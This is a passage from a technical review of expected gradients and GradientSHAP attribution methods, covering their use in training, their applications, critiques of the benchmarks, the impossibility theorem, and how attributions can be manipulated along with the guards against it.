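Here $\Phi$ contains the attributions for the training examples, $\Omega$ turns them into a single penalty that is lower when they have the desired pattern, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. If two models fit the data equally well, training favours the one that uses its inputs in the desired way.

Erion and colleagues trace the idea to a 2017 paper by Andrew Ross and colleagues, who marked the features that should not matter in each example and penalised their gradients. This method requires knowing in advance which features shouldn't matter. A feature with a large effect can also have a gradient close to zero, as in the saturated function. Erion and colleagues penalise expected gradients instead, and their penalties specify only how the attributions should relate to each other.

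| Data | Quantity that training lowers | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Absolute differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels | Smooth attribution maps |
| Gene activity | Squared differences between the average importance of related genes | Related genes matter about equally |
| Patient records | Minus the Gini coefficient of the features' average importance | A few features matter and the rest hardly do |

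Average importance means the mean absolute attribution over the examples. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is 0 if all features are equally important. With four features, it reaches 0.75 if one of them has all the importance. It stays the same if every attribution shrinks by the same factor, so a model can't lower the penalty by only making its attributions smaller. Shrinking the attributions would lower the image penalty, so Erion and colleagues first divided them by their standard deviation.

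### Training with one draw

Integrated gradients requires too many gradient computations per example to be practical during training. Erion and colleagues cite a study in which it made training up to 30 times slower, even though the gradients passed through only part of the network. With GradientSHAP, one draw per example can be enough, because the errors average out over many training steps. Training already relies on the same averaging when the loss is estimated from a small batch of examples instead of the whole dataset.

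The batch can also supply the baselines. In a batch of 128 images, shifting the list by one place pairs each image with another. Further shifts provide more baselines without loading extra data. With one draw per image, every training image serves as a baseline once per pass through the data.

To lower the penalty, the program needs to know how the attributions change with the parameters. For one draw, this is

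$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta}\,\widehat{\mathrm{EG}}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial \theta\,\partial x_i}\bigl(b + \alpha(x - b)\bigr).$$

Differentiating the attribution produces a second derivative because the attribution already contains a first derivative. Software computes it by running a backward pass through the calculation of the first gradient, without forming the full matrix of second derivatives.

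A penalty computed from unbiased attributions can still be biased. If the penalty squares an attribution estimated from a single draw, its expected value is the square of the exact attribution plus the variance of the estimate. Training therefore also reduces the variation between draws. For images, the one-draw penalty favours a network whose gradients are smooth at each sampled point, which is a stricter condition than smoothness of their average.

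In ReLU networks, averaging over draws can also miss a parameter's effect on the attribution. For example, let $f(x) = \max(0, x - \theta)$ with baseline 0, input 1 and $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The exact attribution is $1 - \theta$, so raising $\theta$ lowers it. But each draw gives a slope of 0 or 1, and a tiny change in $\theta$ almost never switches the slope from one to the other. The second derivative is therefore 0 at practically every draw, and averaging more draws doesn't help. Parameters that multiply the input still get a signal, because they change the slope directly. That was apparently enough in the mortality experiment below, which used ReLU units and produced sparser models.

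### Results on images, genes and patients

For the image experiment, Erion and colleagues trained a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10 with one draw per image. They added random noise to the test images and measured accuracy, with five training runs per method. At high noise levels, the network trained with a smoothness penalty on its attributions was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary network. Applying the same penalty to plain gradients didn't achieve this.

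The smoothing also lowered accuracy on clean images, from 0.93 to 0.85. Erion and colleagues had chosen the strongest smoothing that kept test accuracy within 10 percent of the ordinary network's. With a limit of 1 percent, most of the lost accuracy returned, but robustness improved only slightly, and the penalty on plain gradients also gave a modest improvement.

| Dataset and setting | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
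|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 percent limit | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 percent limit | 0.930 | 0.925 |
| MNIST, 1 percent limit | 0.9925 | 0.9836 |
| ImageNet, one epoch of further training | 0.709 | 0.699 |
| ImageNet, 1.25 epochs, stronger penalty at the end | 0.709 | 0.674 |

On MNIST, penalising plain gradients gave similar robustness and slightly higher accuracy, 0.9888. The main evidence for using expected gradients on images therefore comes from the looser CIFAR-10 setting, where using them lowers accuracy by eight points.

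In the gene experiment, a network predicted how well drugs kill cancer cells from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. The data covered 218 patients and 145 drugs, and no patient appeared in both the training and test sets. Erion and colleagues first trained the network normally, then trained it for five more epochs, alternating between the usual loss and the gene penalty, with 10 draws per example. Over 10 retrainings, the penalty significantly improved the predictions ($p = 0.002$). A randomised gene graph, the same penalty on plain gradients, and extra training without a penalty did not significantly improve them.

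These controls make it likely that the biological graph helped. But the $p$-value measures variation between training runs, and a different selection of patients might change the result. The most important genes also belonged to many more known biological pathways than before. This is weaker evidence because, as Erion and colleagues acknowledge, the penalty itself makes related genes similarly important.

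The mortality experiment tested whether a sparse model learns better from little data. The models predicted whether people in a US health survey were alive ten years later, using 35 measurements such as age and blood tests. Erion and colleagues trained each model on 100 people, used another 100 to choose its settings, and tested it on the rest of the roughly 13,000. They repeated this 200 times with new random selections.

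The Gini penalty on expected gradients gave more accurate and sparser models than the standard penalties on network weights ($p < 0.0001$ for each comparison). Replacing expected gradients with plain gradients made the predictions worse, and so did replacing the Gini coefficient with the sum of the absolute attributions. The Gini penalty result is the strongest of the three, because the penalty improved accuracy on ordinary test data and the comparison covered many different training sets.

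### Later tests

One sampled baseline isn't always enough. The mortality experiment used all 100 training patients as baselines, and *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) repeated it with just one. With one baseline, expected gradients did worse than a rival method that also needs a single gradient. Expected gradients needed about 32 baselines to match the rival and did slightly better with more. In the original set-up, the 100 patients formed a single batch and training ran for 100 epochs, so errors could average out over only 100 updates, whereas an image dataset provides hundreds of updates in each epoch.

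The rival method removes the biases (constant terms) from every layer of a ReLU network. Doubling all the inputs then doubles the output, so the gradient is the same everywhere on the line from a baseline of zeros to the input, and a single gradient gives integrated gradients exactly. For a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, removing the biases lowered top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among the five highest-scoring classes) from 92.56 to 91.12 percent. Training this network with 32 baselines would take about 130 times as long as with the rival method.

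The faster method uses a fixed baseline of zeros. This baseline is sensible for the mortality data because Erion and colleagues had rescaled every feature to have an average of zero. On data where zero has no such meaning, the method's attributions could be much less useful.

Another competing method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), penalises the attribution of a chosen group of features. Erion and colleagues call the published comparison between CDEP and expected gradients inconclusive. CDEP did better on coloured digits and worse on a greyscale dataset with decoys. Its developers left expected gradients out of a third test, on images of skin cancer, because they found it too slow. Erion and colleagues reran that test's set-up and found expected gradients faster than CDEP when both trained the whole network. They compared speed and memory, so the rerun doesn't show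 which method would classify skin cancer better.

### Finding the important regions of a turbulent flow

Turbulent flow near a wall contains recognisable structures, including long streaks of fast or slow fluid and rotating vortices. Physicists have studied them for decades, but identifying a structure doesn't reveal how much it affects what the flow does next. Cremades, Hoyas and Vinuesa (2024) used GradientSHAP to study this effect in *Classically studied coherent structures only paint a partial picture of wall-bounded turbulence*.

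The researchers trained a network on simulated flow between two walls. It used the velocities at one moment to predict those a short time later, with an error of about 1 percent. Each prediction consists of millions of numbers, so they added a final layer that compares it with the simulated flow and returns a single number, the mean squared error. The attributions divide this error among the inputs. A negative attribution means knowing the velocity at that point reduced the error.

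The only baseline was the mean flow, which has no turbulent fluctuations. In *What explainable deep learning reveals about wall-bounded turbulence*, Reverte-Badillo, Cremades and colleagues (2026) point out that the method therefore reduces to integrated gradients with random positions, and they give the number of positions as 200. To reduce noise, Cremades and colleagues also shifted the flow along the channel in 10 different ways and averaged the results. The shifts don't change the physics because the simulated channel repeats at its edges.

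Shapley sampling was infeasible because the grid has $384 \times 201 \times 288$ points with three velocity components each, or about 67 million features, and a single order of arrival would take about 67 million runs of the network. *Additive-feature-attribution methods* (2024), a review of such applications by the same three researchers, gives this kind of computational burden as the reason for using gradients on large networks. An earlier study, *Identifying regions of importance in wall-bounded turbulence through explainable deep learning* (Cremades, 2023), computed SHAP values for whole structures instead. This leaves far fewer players, but researchers have to define the structures first.

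Cremades and colleagues marked the regions where attributions were unusually large for that distance from the wall. About 60 percent of the volume of these regions lay in areas of intense momentum transfer, which physicists call Q events. At intermediate distances from the wall, almost 90 percent lay inside streaks. Vortices overlapped the marked regions much less. No classical type of structure matched the marked regions throughout the channel, so Cremades and colleagues concluded that each type gives only a partial account of the flow.

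They call the method objective, but the result depends on the baseline, the threshold and the output they chose to explain. Explaining the prediction error, in particular, favours strong fluctuations. Suppose the flow doesn't change and the network correctly predicts that. If $x_i$ is the fluctuation at a point, the network's prediction at position $\alpha$ on the line is $\alpha x_i$, while the target remains $x_i$. The squared error is $(1 - \alpha)^2 x_i^2$, and the attribution is

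$$x_i \int_0^1 -2(1 - \alpha)\,x_i\, d\alpha = -x_i^2.$$

Its size is the square of the fluctuation, which is a measure of kinetic energy. Real flow changes, so the real attributions contain more information than this. But one would expect an overlap with energetic structures even from this trivial network.

Reverte-Badillo and colleagues therefore compared regions of similar energy and distance from the wall, and measured how surprising each change in velocity was given the starting velocity. In fluid near the wall but outside classical structures, points with surprising changes were about 11 times as likely to have large attributions as points with unsurprising ones. The factor was 5 in a faster flow, and only about 1.3 inside classical structures. The attributions seem to contain some information about how the flow develops that energy alone does not provide.

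After matching the energy and giving each boundary equal weight, Reverte-Badillo and colleagues also found no clear difference in how common surprising changes were at boundaries between fast and slow fluid in the marked regions and at similar boundaries elsewhere. Before these adjustments, the changes were about three times as common at the boundaries in the marked regions.

The single baseline also gives an attribution of 0 to any velocity component that equals its mean, even on a boundary where the flow is changing quickly, just as a black baseline image gives 0 to black pixels. The other two components can still contribute to the point's attribution.

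These attributions don't show what would happen if someone altered the flow. Kosuke Osawa and Javier Jiménez tested that by changing parts of a simulated flow and running the simulation again. Sweeps, in which fast fluid moves towards the wall, had the most influence. Cremades and colleagues also found large attributions in sweeps near the wall, which supports their method at least in that region. *Explainable deep learning reveals the physical mechanisms behind the turbulent kinetic energy* (2026) extends the approach to the processes that create, move and dissipate turbulent energy.

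### Explaining a change between two forecasts

US banks regularly forecast their credit losses for regulators and for their accounts. When the forecast changes, managers want to know why, but the loans, the economic scenario and the models may all have changed since the last run. Mei and Lin describe the usual procedure, a "walk" that switches the inputs to their new values one at a time and records how the forecast moves.

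The result depends on the order. Suppose the forecast loss is the loan balance times the default rate. If the balance rises from 100 to 120 and the rate from 2 to 3 percent, the loss rises from 2 to 3.6.

| Method | Due to the balance | Due to the default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Walk, balance first | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Walk, default rate first | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Expected gradients, first run as baseline | 0.5 | 1.1 |

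The last two rows agree because the model is linear in each input separately. They can differ if the default rate is a curved function of unemployment or house prices.

Mei and Lin see two advantages of GradientSHAP over Shapley sampling for inputs that vary continuously. It takes less computation when a scenario specifies many economic variables over several years, and it avoids hybrid runs that combine old and new inputs. Some hybrid runs are impossible, for example when a new model needs data that the old loan file doesn't contain.

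Neither advantage matters much when the inputs form a few large groups. Mei and Lin list five: loans, scenario, models, business assumptions and manual adjustments. Exact Shapley values for five groups take only 30 runs beyond the two the bank already has. Mei and Lin recommend exact values as the benchmark in such cases and conclude that no method is best for every forecast. They don't test any of the methods on a forecast, so it remains unknown how much the methods differ in a real banking system.

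### Interactions between pairs of features

An attribution doesn't show whether a feature acted alone or together with another. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021) address this in *Explaining Explanations* by applying integrated gradients twice. The attribution of feature $i$ is itself a function of the input, so the method can divide it among all the features. The share that goes to feature $j$ measures the interaction between $i$ and $j$.

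Averaging over baselines gives what they call expected Hessians, after the Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives. For two different features,

$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{b,\,\alpha,\,\alpha'}\left[(x_i - b_i)(x_j - b_j)\,\alpha\alpha'\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\bigl(b + \alpha\alpha'(x - b)\bigr)\right],$$

where $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ are independent positions between 0 and 1. A similar formula with an extra first-derivative term gives $\Gamma_{ii}$, the share that feature $i$ keeps for itself.

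In the running example, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2^2$ with input $(2, 1)$ and baselines $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, the values are:

| | Share from $x_1$ | Share from $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution of $x_1$ | 11/18 | 2/9 | 5/6 |
| Attribution of $x_2$ | 2/9 | 4/9 | 2/3 |

The rows add up to the expected gradients. The diagonal entries, which Janizek and colleagues call main effects, don't measure the effect of changing one feature alone. Changing either feature alone from the baseline $(0, 0)$ leaves the output at 0, but this baseline still contributes to both diagonal entries.

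One example is the sentence "this movie was not bad". A language model that rated it positive had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", although "bad" counted as negative by itself. A simpler network that rated the sentence negative had mostly negative interactions. Separate scores for the two words would not show that the first model had accounted for the negation.

ReLU networks also need special treatment here because they are piecewise linear. Their second derivatives are 0 almost everywhere, so the formula would give 0 for every interaction. Replacing ReLU with a smooth function such as $\log(1 + e^z)$ fixes this. The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of features. The mortality data, with 118 features after encoding, have 6,903 pairs, while the turbulence network has more than $10^{15}$.

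## How the attributions hold up in tests

Researchers test for effects that accurate attributions should have, because nobody knows the true attributions for a trained network. But a method can also score well on these tests for reasons other than accuracy.

| Test | Procedure | Another possible reason for a good score |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Replace the top-ranked features and see how far the output moves | The altered input is unlike the training data |
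| Overlap | Count how many top-ranked pixels lie inside a region that people marked | The map traces edges, whatever the network does |
| Planted features | Train on data in which the researchers decided what matters | The planted signal is simpler than real ones |
| Randomised weights | Reset some of the network's weights and see whether the map changes | The map is mostly noise and changes anyway |

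Tests with planted features come closest to checking attributions against a known answer. Expected gradients passed one such test by highlighting the corner that revealed the digit. But researchers know only what is in the data, and the network may have learned something slightly different.

### The original benchmark

Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients, plain gradients and random attributions on synthetic data. The data had 60 features, some in groups of three with a correlation of 0.99, and the label was a linear function of the features. They trained each model on 900 examples and tested it on 100. For expected gradients they used 200 baselines, because they found that the attributions had largely settled after 100 to 200.

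The comparison used 18 metrics from the SHAP library. Each metric masks features in an order set by their attributions and measures the area under the resulting curve. The 18 metrics cover every combination of three choices: whether to keep or remove the top-ranked features, whether to rank by positive, negative or absolute attribution, and whether to replace a masked feature with its mean, a resampled value or an imputed one. "Keep positive", for example, first masks the features with the least positive attributions. Masking features that lower the output makes it rise, and a better ranking makes it rise sooner.

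A higher score is better on every metric. These are four of them:

| Metric | Expected gradients | Integrated gradients | Plain gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep positive, mean | 3.731 | 3.667 | 0.096 | 0.033 |
| Keep absolute, imputed | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.887 | 0.715 |
| Remove positive, imputed | 3.525 | 3.365 | −0.020 | −0.106 |
| Remove absolute, imputed | 0.880 | 0.822 | 0.616 | 0.275 |

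Expected gradients beat integrated gradients in 17 of the 18 comparisons, typically by about 2 percent; the exception is in the second row. Plain gradients did hardly better than chance on the metrics that use the sign. This is expected for a linear rule, because the gradient is the same for every input and so can't show whether a particular input's value is above or below average. The benchmark is therefore good evidence for multiplying by the difference from a baseline, but much weaker evidence for using many baselines instead of one.

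Erion and colleagues report $p = 0.000072$ for the comparison with integrated gradients. This is the probability that a fair coin lands heads at least 17 times in 18 tosses, $19/2^{18}$. But the 18 metrics share the same data and models, so they aren't independent, as coin tosses are. If they always agreed, they would amount to a single toss, and the $p$-value would be 0.5. The strength of the evidence lies somewhere between these two values, but we can't tell where from the reported figure.

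They repeated the benchmark on data with independent features and describe expected gradients as the best method on all 18 metrics. However, it ties with integrated gradients on two of those metrics at the three decimal places they report.

### An independent comparison on images

The benchmark compared a new method with a few alternatives chosen by its inventors. A 2026 study with no new method to promote, *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tests five methods, including GradientSHAP, on 11 image networks and three datasets: chest X-rays with COVID infections, photographs of cats and dogs, and chest X-rays with collapsed lungs. People had marked the infection, animal or collapsed area in each image.

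The study's main score is the share of the $K$ top-ranked pixels that lie inside the marked region, where $K$ is the number of pixels in that region. A random ranking's average score equals the fraction of the image that the region covers. The table averages the scores over the 11 networks, each tested on 600 images across three training runs.

| Method | COVID | Pets | Collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|---|
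| Random ranking | 18.1% | 29.7% | 1.4% |
| GradientSHAP | 21.7% | 34.5% | 2.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 21.9% | 34.7% | 2.6% |
| Gradient at the input | 28.2% | 34.3% | 2.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 25.5% | 37.4% | 1.6% |
| Feature permutation | 31.6% | 32.2% | 1.5% |

Grad-CAM works from the last convolutional layer and gives a coarse map. Feature permutation shuffles square patches of pixels between images. GradientSHAP scored a little above chance everywhere and was never the best method. On the COVID images, the gradient alone did clearly better than GradientSHAP.

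GradientSHAP and integrated gradients differed by at most 0.4 percentage points on every network. Integrated gradients was ahead in 25 of the 33 comparisons and GradientSHAP in 4, with 4 ties. Applying the original benchmark's coin-toss test to the 29 comparisons without a tie gives $p = 0.00005$ in favour of integrated gradients. This is smaller than the $p$-value Erion and colleagues found in the other direction, but the difference between the methods would hardly matter to anyone looking at the maps. These comparisons also share images and networks, so this $p$-value is no more reliable than theirs.

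The study's description of GradientSHAP omits the baselines and the number of draws. If it used Captum's default of 5 draws, sampling error could have distorted the ranking of individual pixels and lowered the score. If it used a single black baseline, GradientSHAP would estimate integrated gradients, and nearly equal scores for the two methods would be expected. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well expected gradients perform with a dataset of baselines and enough draws.

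Resolution also affects the results, because two of the competing methods score whole regions, which averages out pixel-level noise. Summing GradientSHAP's attributions within the same regions would have made the comparison fairer.

A second score in the study takes account of sign. It averages the share of positive attribution that lies inside the marked region and the share of negative attribution that lies outside. If $p$ is the share of positive attribution inside and $q$ the share of negative attribution inside, the score is

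$$\frac{p + (1 - q)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p - q}{2}.$$

GradientSHAP scored between 0.495 and 0.503 on every network and dataset. The study correctly treats 0.5 as the score of random attributions, but a map with all its attributions inside the marked region also scores exactly 0.5, because $p$ and $q$ are then both 1. So the result shows that positive and negative attributions were spread over the image in the same way, which is common when the sign flips from one pixel to the next. It doesn't show that the attributions were in the wrong place.

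On the collapsed lungs, the maps for networks that classified reasonably well overlapped the marked areas barely better than chance. The study suggests that these networks relied on something outside the marked areas, such as an artefact of how the X-ray was taken. That is plausible, but the maps could also be wrong about what the networks used, and an overlap score can't show which explanation is right. The marked areas are also tiny, averaging 1.4 percent of the image.

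The study also resets the weights of ten randomly chosen layers and compares the maps before and after. It measures the change as 1 minus the absolute correlation, so a larger number means the map depends more on what the network learned. GradientSHAP's maps changed more than those from integrated gradients on all eight networks, for example 0.77 against 0.69 on ResNet-18.

This score is flawed for methods that use random draws, because differences between the draws also raise it. If two GradientSHAP maps of the same unchanged network have a correlation of 0.9 because they used different draws, the test would report a change of 0.1. A map of pure noise would score close to 1. Using the same draws for both maps would fix this. Another option is to measure how much the map changes between two runs on the original network and compare that change with the test's score. Without such a control,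 GradientSHAP's higher scores may partly reflect its sampling error.

### Removal tests depend on the replacement value

A removal test, like the comparisons of baselines, may favour methods that represent a missing feature the way the test does. For example, suppose the model is linear, $f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2$, the input is $(2, 5)$, and both features average 1 in the dataset.

| Replacement value | Fall in output from replacing $x_1$ | Fall in output from replacing $x_2$ |
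|---|---|---|
| Zero | 6 | 5 |
| Dataset mean | 3 | 4 |

In a deletion test, the best order for removing features is the one that lowers the output fastest. Here that order starts with feature 1 if the test replaces deleted features with zeros, and with feature 2 if it replaces them with their means. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros attributes 6 to feature 1 and 5 to feature 2, so it scores better when the test uses zeros. Expected gradients attributes 3 and 4, so it scores better when the test uses means.

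In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove results of this kind for linear models in general. If the test replaces features with zeros, the best methods for deletion include integrated gradients and gradient times input. If it adds uniform noise instead, the average change in the output depends only on the feature's coefficient, not its value, and the plain gradient and SmoothGrad become the best methods.

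Two of the three replacements in the original benchmark were the feature's mean and a resampled value. For a linear model, the expected gradients attribution is exactly the average fall in output that either replacement causes. If the network had learned the linear rule perfectly, no method could have beaten expected gradients on the metrics that used those two replacements. The features had a mean of zero, so integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros would have had practically the same advantage, which may be why the margins were small.

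Picard and colleagues used deletion to rank more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. For the same ResNet50, the ranking changed substantially depending on whether the deleted pixels were replaced with noise, a constant, a local average or a version of the image with part of its frequency content removed. The same happened with a vision transformer. An earlier group had proposed a metric called SRG to make such rankings consistent, but the rankings were inconsistent again when more methods and replacements were tested.

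The ranking by insertion, which starts from an image made entirely of replacement values and adds the top-ranked pixels first, was much more stable. Picard and colleagues argue that this stability is misleading. They measured how unfamiliar each altered image was to the network by its distance from the nearest normal example in the network's internal representation. About 80 percent of the insertion score came from highly unfamiliar images, while most of the deletion score came from early steps, when the image was still nearly intact. Insertion therefore mainly measures how quickly adding pixels in the ranked order produces an image familiar to the network.

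In the earlier ImageNet comparison, the local baselines scored clearly better on insertion but only slightly better on deletion. If Picard and colleagues are right, most of that lead comes from images on which the network's behaviour means little.

An ideal replacement would erase information without making the image unfamiliar, but none of the standard ones did. Those that removed more information also made the images less familiar. Even on images made entirely of replacement values, the network often predicted some class with confidence. Picard and colleagues suggest constructing a replacement image for each network by searching for one that brings the activations in the network's second-to-last layer to zero. This improves the trade-off by their measures, but the test then differs between networks, so one couldn't use it to compare attributions across them.

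Comparing deletion scores across networks is risky because the scores depend more on the network than on the attribution method. In the experiments of Tran and colleagues, the deletion score of expected gradients ranged from 0.021 on MobileNetV2 to 0.132 on a vision transformer, while switching to their weighted version never changed the score on any one network by more than 0.026. A deletion score from one paper therefore can't be compared with a score from another.

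### Disagreement between methods and between models

Attribution methods often disagree, so agreement between them is hard to rely on in place of a trustworthy test, which is lacking. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Attribution methods that use different baselines or divide interactions differently should disagree, so much of the disagreement between them isn't error. Agreement doesn't prove that attributions are correct either, since integrated gradients and GradientSHAP share most of their arithmetic and would share most of their errors.

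A different kind of disagreement remains even if everyone settles on one method and one set of baselines. Laberge and colleagues trained five networks of the same design on 1,000 points from the formula

$$y = -8\cos(x_1 - x_2)\cos(x_1 + x_2) + 1.5x_3$$

plus a little noise. A fourth feature played no part. The networks had typical errors between 0.47 and 0.62, against a spread of 4.91 in the values they were predicting, so there was little reason to prefer any of them. Laberge and colleagues then computed Shapley values for one input at which all four features were equal. Features 1 and 2 are interchangeable in the formula and in the data, so ideally they would get the same attribution. Four networks ranked feature 2 first and one ranked feature 1 first. The dissenter was the second most accurate of the five.

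Averaging the five networks gave attributions of 4.65 for feature 2 and 3.90 for feature 1. The difference reflects accidents of training, though it could be mistaken for a finding. The unused feature 4 got −0.15, which by the dummy axiom means that the averaged network had learned a slight dependence on it. The attribution correctly reflected this flaw in the network, but someone testing for planted features would have counted the nonzero value as a failure of the attribution method.

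Laberge and colleagues propose reporting only the statements that hold for every sufficiently accurate model. In this example, features 1 and 2 ranked above feature 3, and feature 3 above feature 4, in all five networks, but the order of features 1 and 2 varied. For linear models, kernel regression and random forests, their method can search the whole set of sufficiently accurate models without training each one. It does not yet cover neural networks, so a GradientSHAP user would have to retrain the network several times and compare the attributions, which can miss accurate models that training does not reach.

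A scientist studying a disease should worry if a second, equally accurate network gives different attributions. This isn't a problem for a bank explaining a decision, because the bank needs attributions only for the network it uses.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large group of methods, a positive attribution does not reliably mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and an attribution near zero does not reliably mean that the feature doesn't matter. People often make both inferences. The paper cites a study of clinical trials whose researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the treatment's measured benefit.

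The theorem applies to methods that satisfy completeness and linearity (the paper's term). Linearity means that in an additive model, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, feature $j$ must get the same attribution as it would if $f_j$ were the whole model. Together these properties fix the attributions for every additive model, and expected gradients and the random-baseline Shapley value both give these attributions.

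Expected gradients has both properties for models without jumps. Bilodeau and colleagues' formula for integrated gradients averages over a distribution of baselines, so it is the formula for expected gradients.

A loan score that depends only on income shows the problem. The applicant earns 40 thousand, and the baselines are incomes of 20 and 60 thousand, equally likely. Three models give the scores below, and each model is linear between the listed incomes.

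| Income | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 35 | 45 | 55 | 45 |
| **40** | **50** | **50** | **50** |
| 45 | 55 | 45 | 55 |
| 60 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Attribution of income | 20 | 20 | −10 |

Income gets the same attribution of 20 under models A and B, but a rise in income from 40 to 45 would raise the applicant's score under A and lower it under B. Models A and C produce the same scores as each other for her and for everyone with a similar income, yet their attributions have opposite signs. This is possible because the attribution compares her score with the scores at incomes of 20 and 60, which can take any value regardless of how the model behaves near 40.

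The general proof works the same way. For any behaviour near the input and any number, one can build a model that has that behaviour and gives the feature that number as its attribution, by adjusting the model's outputs further from the input. The proof assumes that some of the baselines lie outside the range the user is asking about, and that the class of models can combine any behaviour inside that range with two straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

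Now suppose a user has to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling, and looks only at the attribution. Let the sensitivity be her lowest probability of recognising a falling model, over all falling models in the class, and the specificity her lowest probability of recognising a rising one. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

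Tossing a coin without looking at the attribution already reaches the theorem's bound, so no rule based on the attribution can have a better guarantee. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because the theorem applies even to the exact average.

The theorem shows that satisfying both axioms doesn't guarantee that an attribution method can be used to determine what happens if a feature changes a little, which the axioms weren't designed to address. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but expected gradients satisfies both axioms.

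These are worst-case results, because the guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, including ones built to mislead. A trained network may be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues first address this with simple random models of the form $ax^n - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They put the chance that the attribution at $x = 1$ has the wrong sign between 25 and 50 percent. For example, if $n = 2$ and the baselines have mean 0 and mean square 0.6, the slope at 1 is $2a - 1$ and the attribution is $0.4a - 1$. The signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30 percent of the time. But their range can't hold for all baselines that meet their stated condition. With a single baseline of 0.9, the signs differ only about 1 percent of the time, because the baseline is so close to 1 that the attribution depends almost entirely on the slope there.

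Their other answer is an experiment on ordinary trained networks. They used eight standard tabular and image datasets, with 10 networks and 20 test examples for each. For every example, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10 percent of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then tested how well the attributions predicted the direction of the change and how well they identified the features to which the output was most sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing. On simple tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple model near the input, could do better. On images, every method performed close to guessing.

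The tabular result is more informative than the image result. The image test changed single pixels, and a single pixel hardly affects an image classifier's output, so there was little for a method to predict. On tables, the simpler methods did well enough to show that the task was possible.

The gradient succeeds because, as Bilodeau and colleagues prove, it gives the correct answer for a small enough change. It fails for larger ones, as it did on the saturated function. To find the effect of a change of a particular size, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the change and running the model again. For the loan applicant, one run with an income of 45 shows the effect of that change, which no attribution could establish.

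The theorem also does not apply if the user draws all the baselines from the range of interest, because its premise about distant baselines then fails. With a single feature and a baseline income of 45, the attribution is the score at 40 minus the score at 45, which is −5 for model A and 5 for model B. This distinguishes the models, but it is the same calculation as running the model at 45, and with several features the attributions would again mix their effects. The user also loses the comparison with the wider population, which may have been the reason for using expected gradients.

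### Deliberate manipulation

The loan models show how an owner could mislead an auditor. Suppose few real applicants earn around 60. Raising the scores there from 30 to 90 turns model A into model C. Decisions for most applicants stay the same, but the attribution for the applicant at 40 falls from 20 to −10. GradientSHAP is vulnerable to such changes because it depends on gradients along the lines between baselines and the input, and most points on those lines match no real case. If two features always have equal values in the data, an owner could also move attribution from one to the other without changing any real prediction.

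Someone who can't modify the model may be able to change its attributions by altering the input instead. Sarpong and Commey note that researchers have used this general approach to produce almost arbitrary attribution maps while barely changing the prediction. A reasonable-looking map therefore doesn't prove that the model is reasonable.

Choosing GradientSHAP's settings is an even easier way to manipulate its attributions than changing the model or the input. The person running it chooses the baselines, the noise and the random seed, and with few draws they can rerun it until they get a ranking they like. Researchers who compare methods can also choose the replacement value in a deletion test, and Picard and colleagues warn that this choice can be used to favour a particular method.

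An auditor can guard against settings chosen to produce a particular result by fixing the baselines, the number of draws and the seeds before seeing any results. This doesn't protect against a doctored model, so the auditor also needs access to the model itself, to change the feature in question on real cases and see how the output changes.
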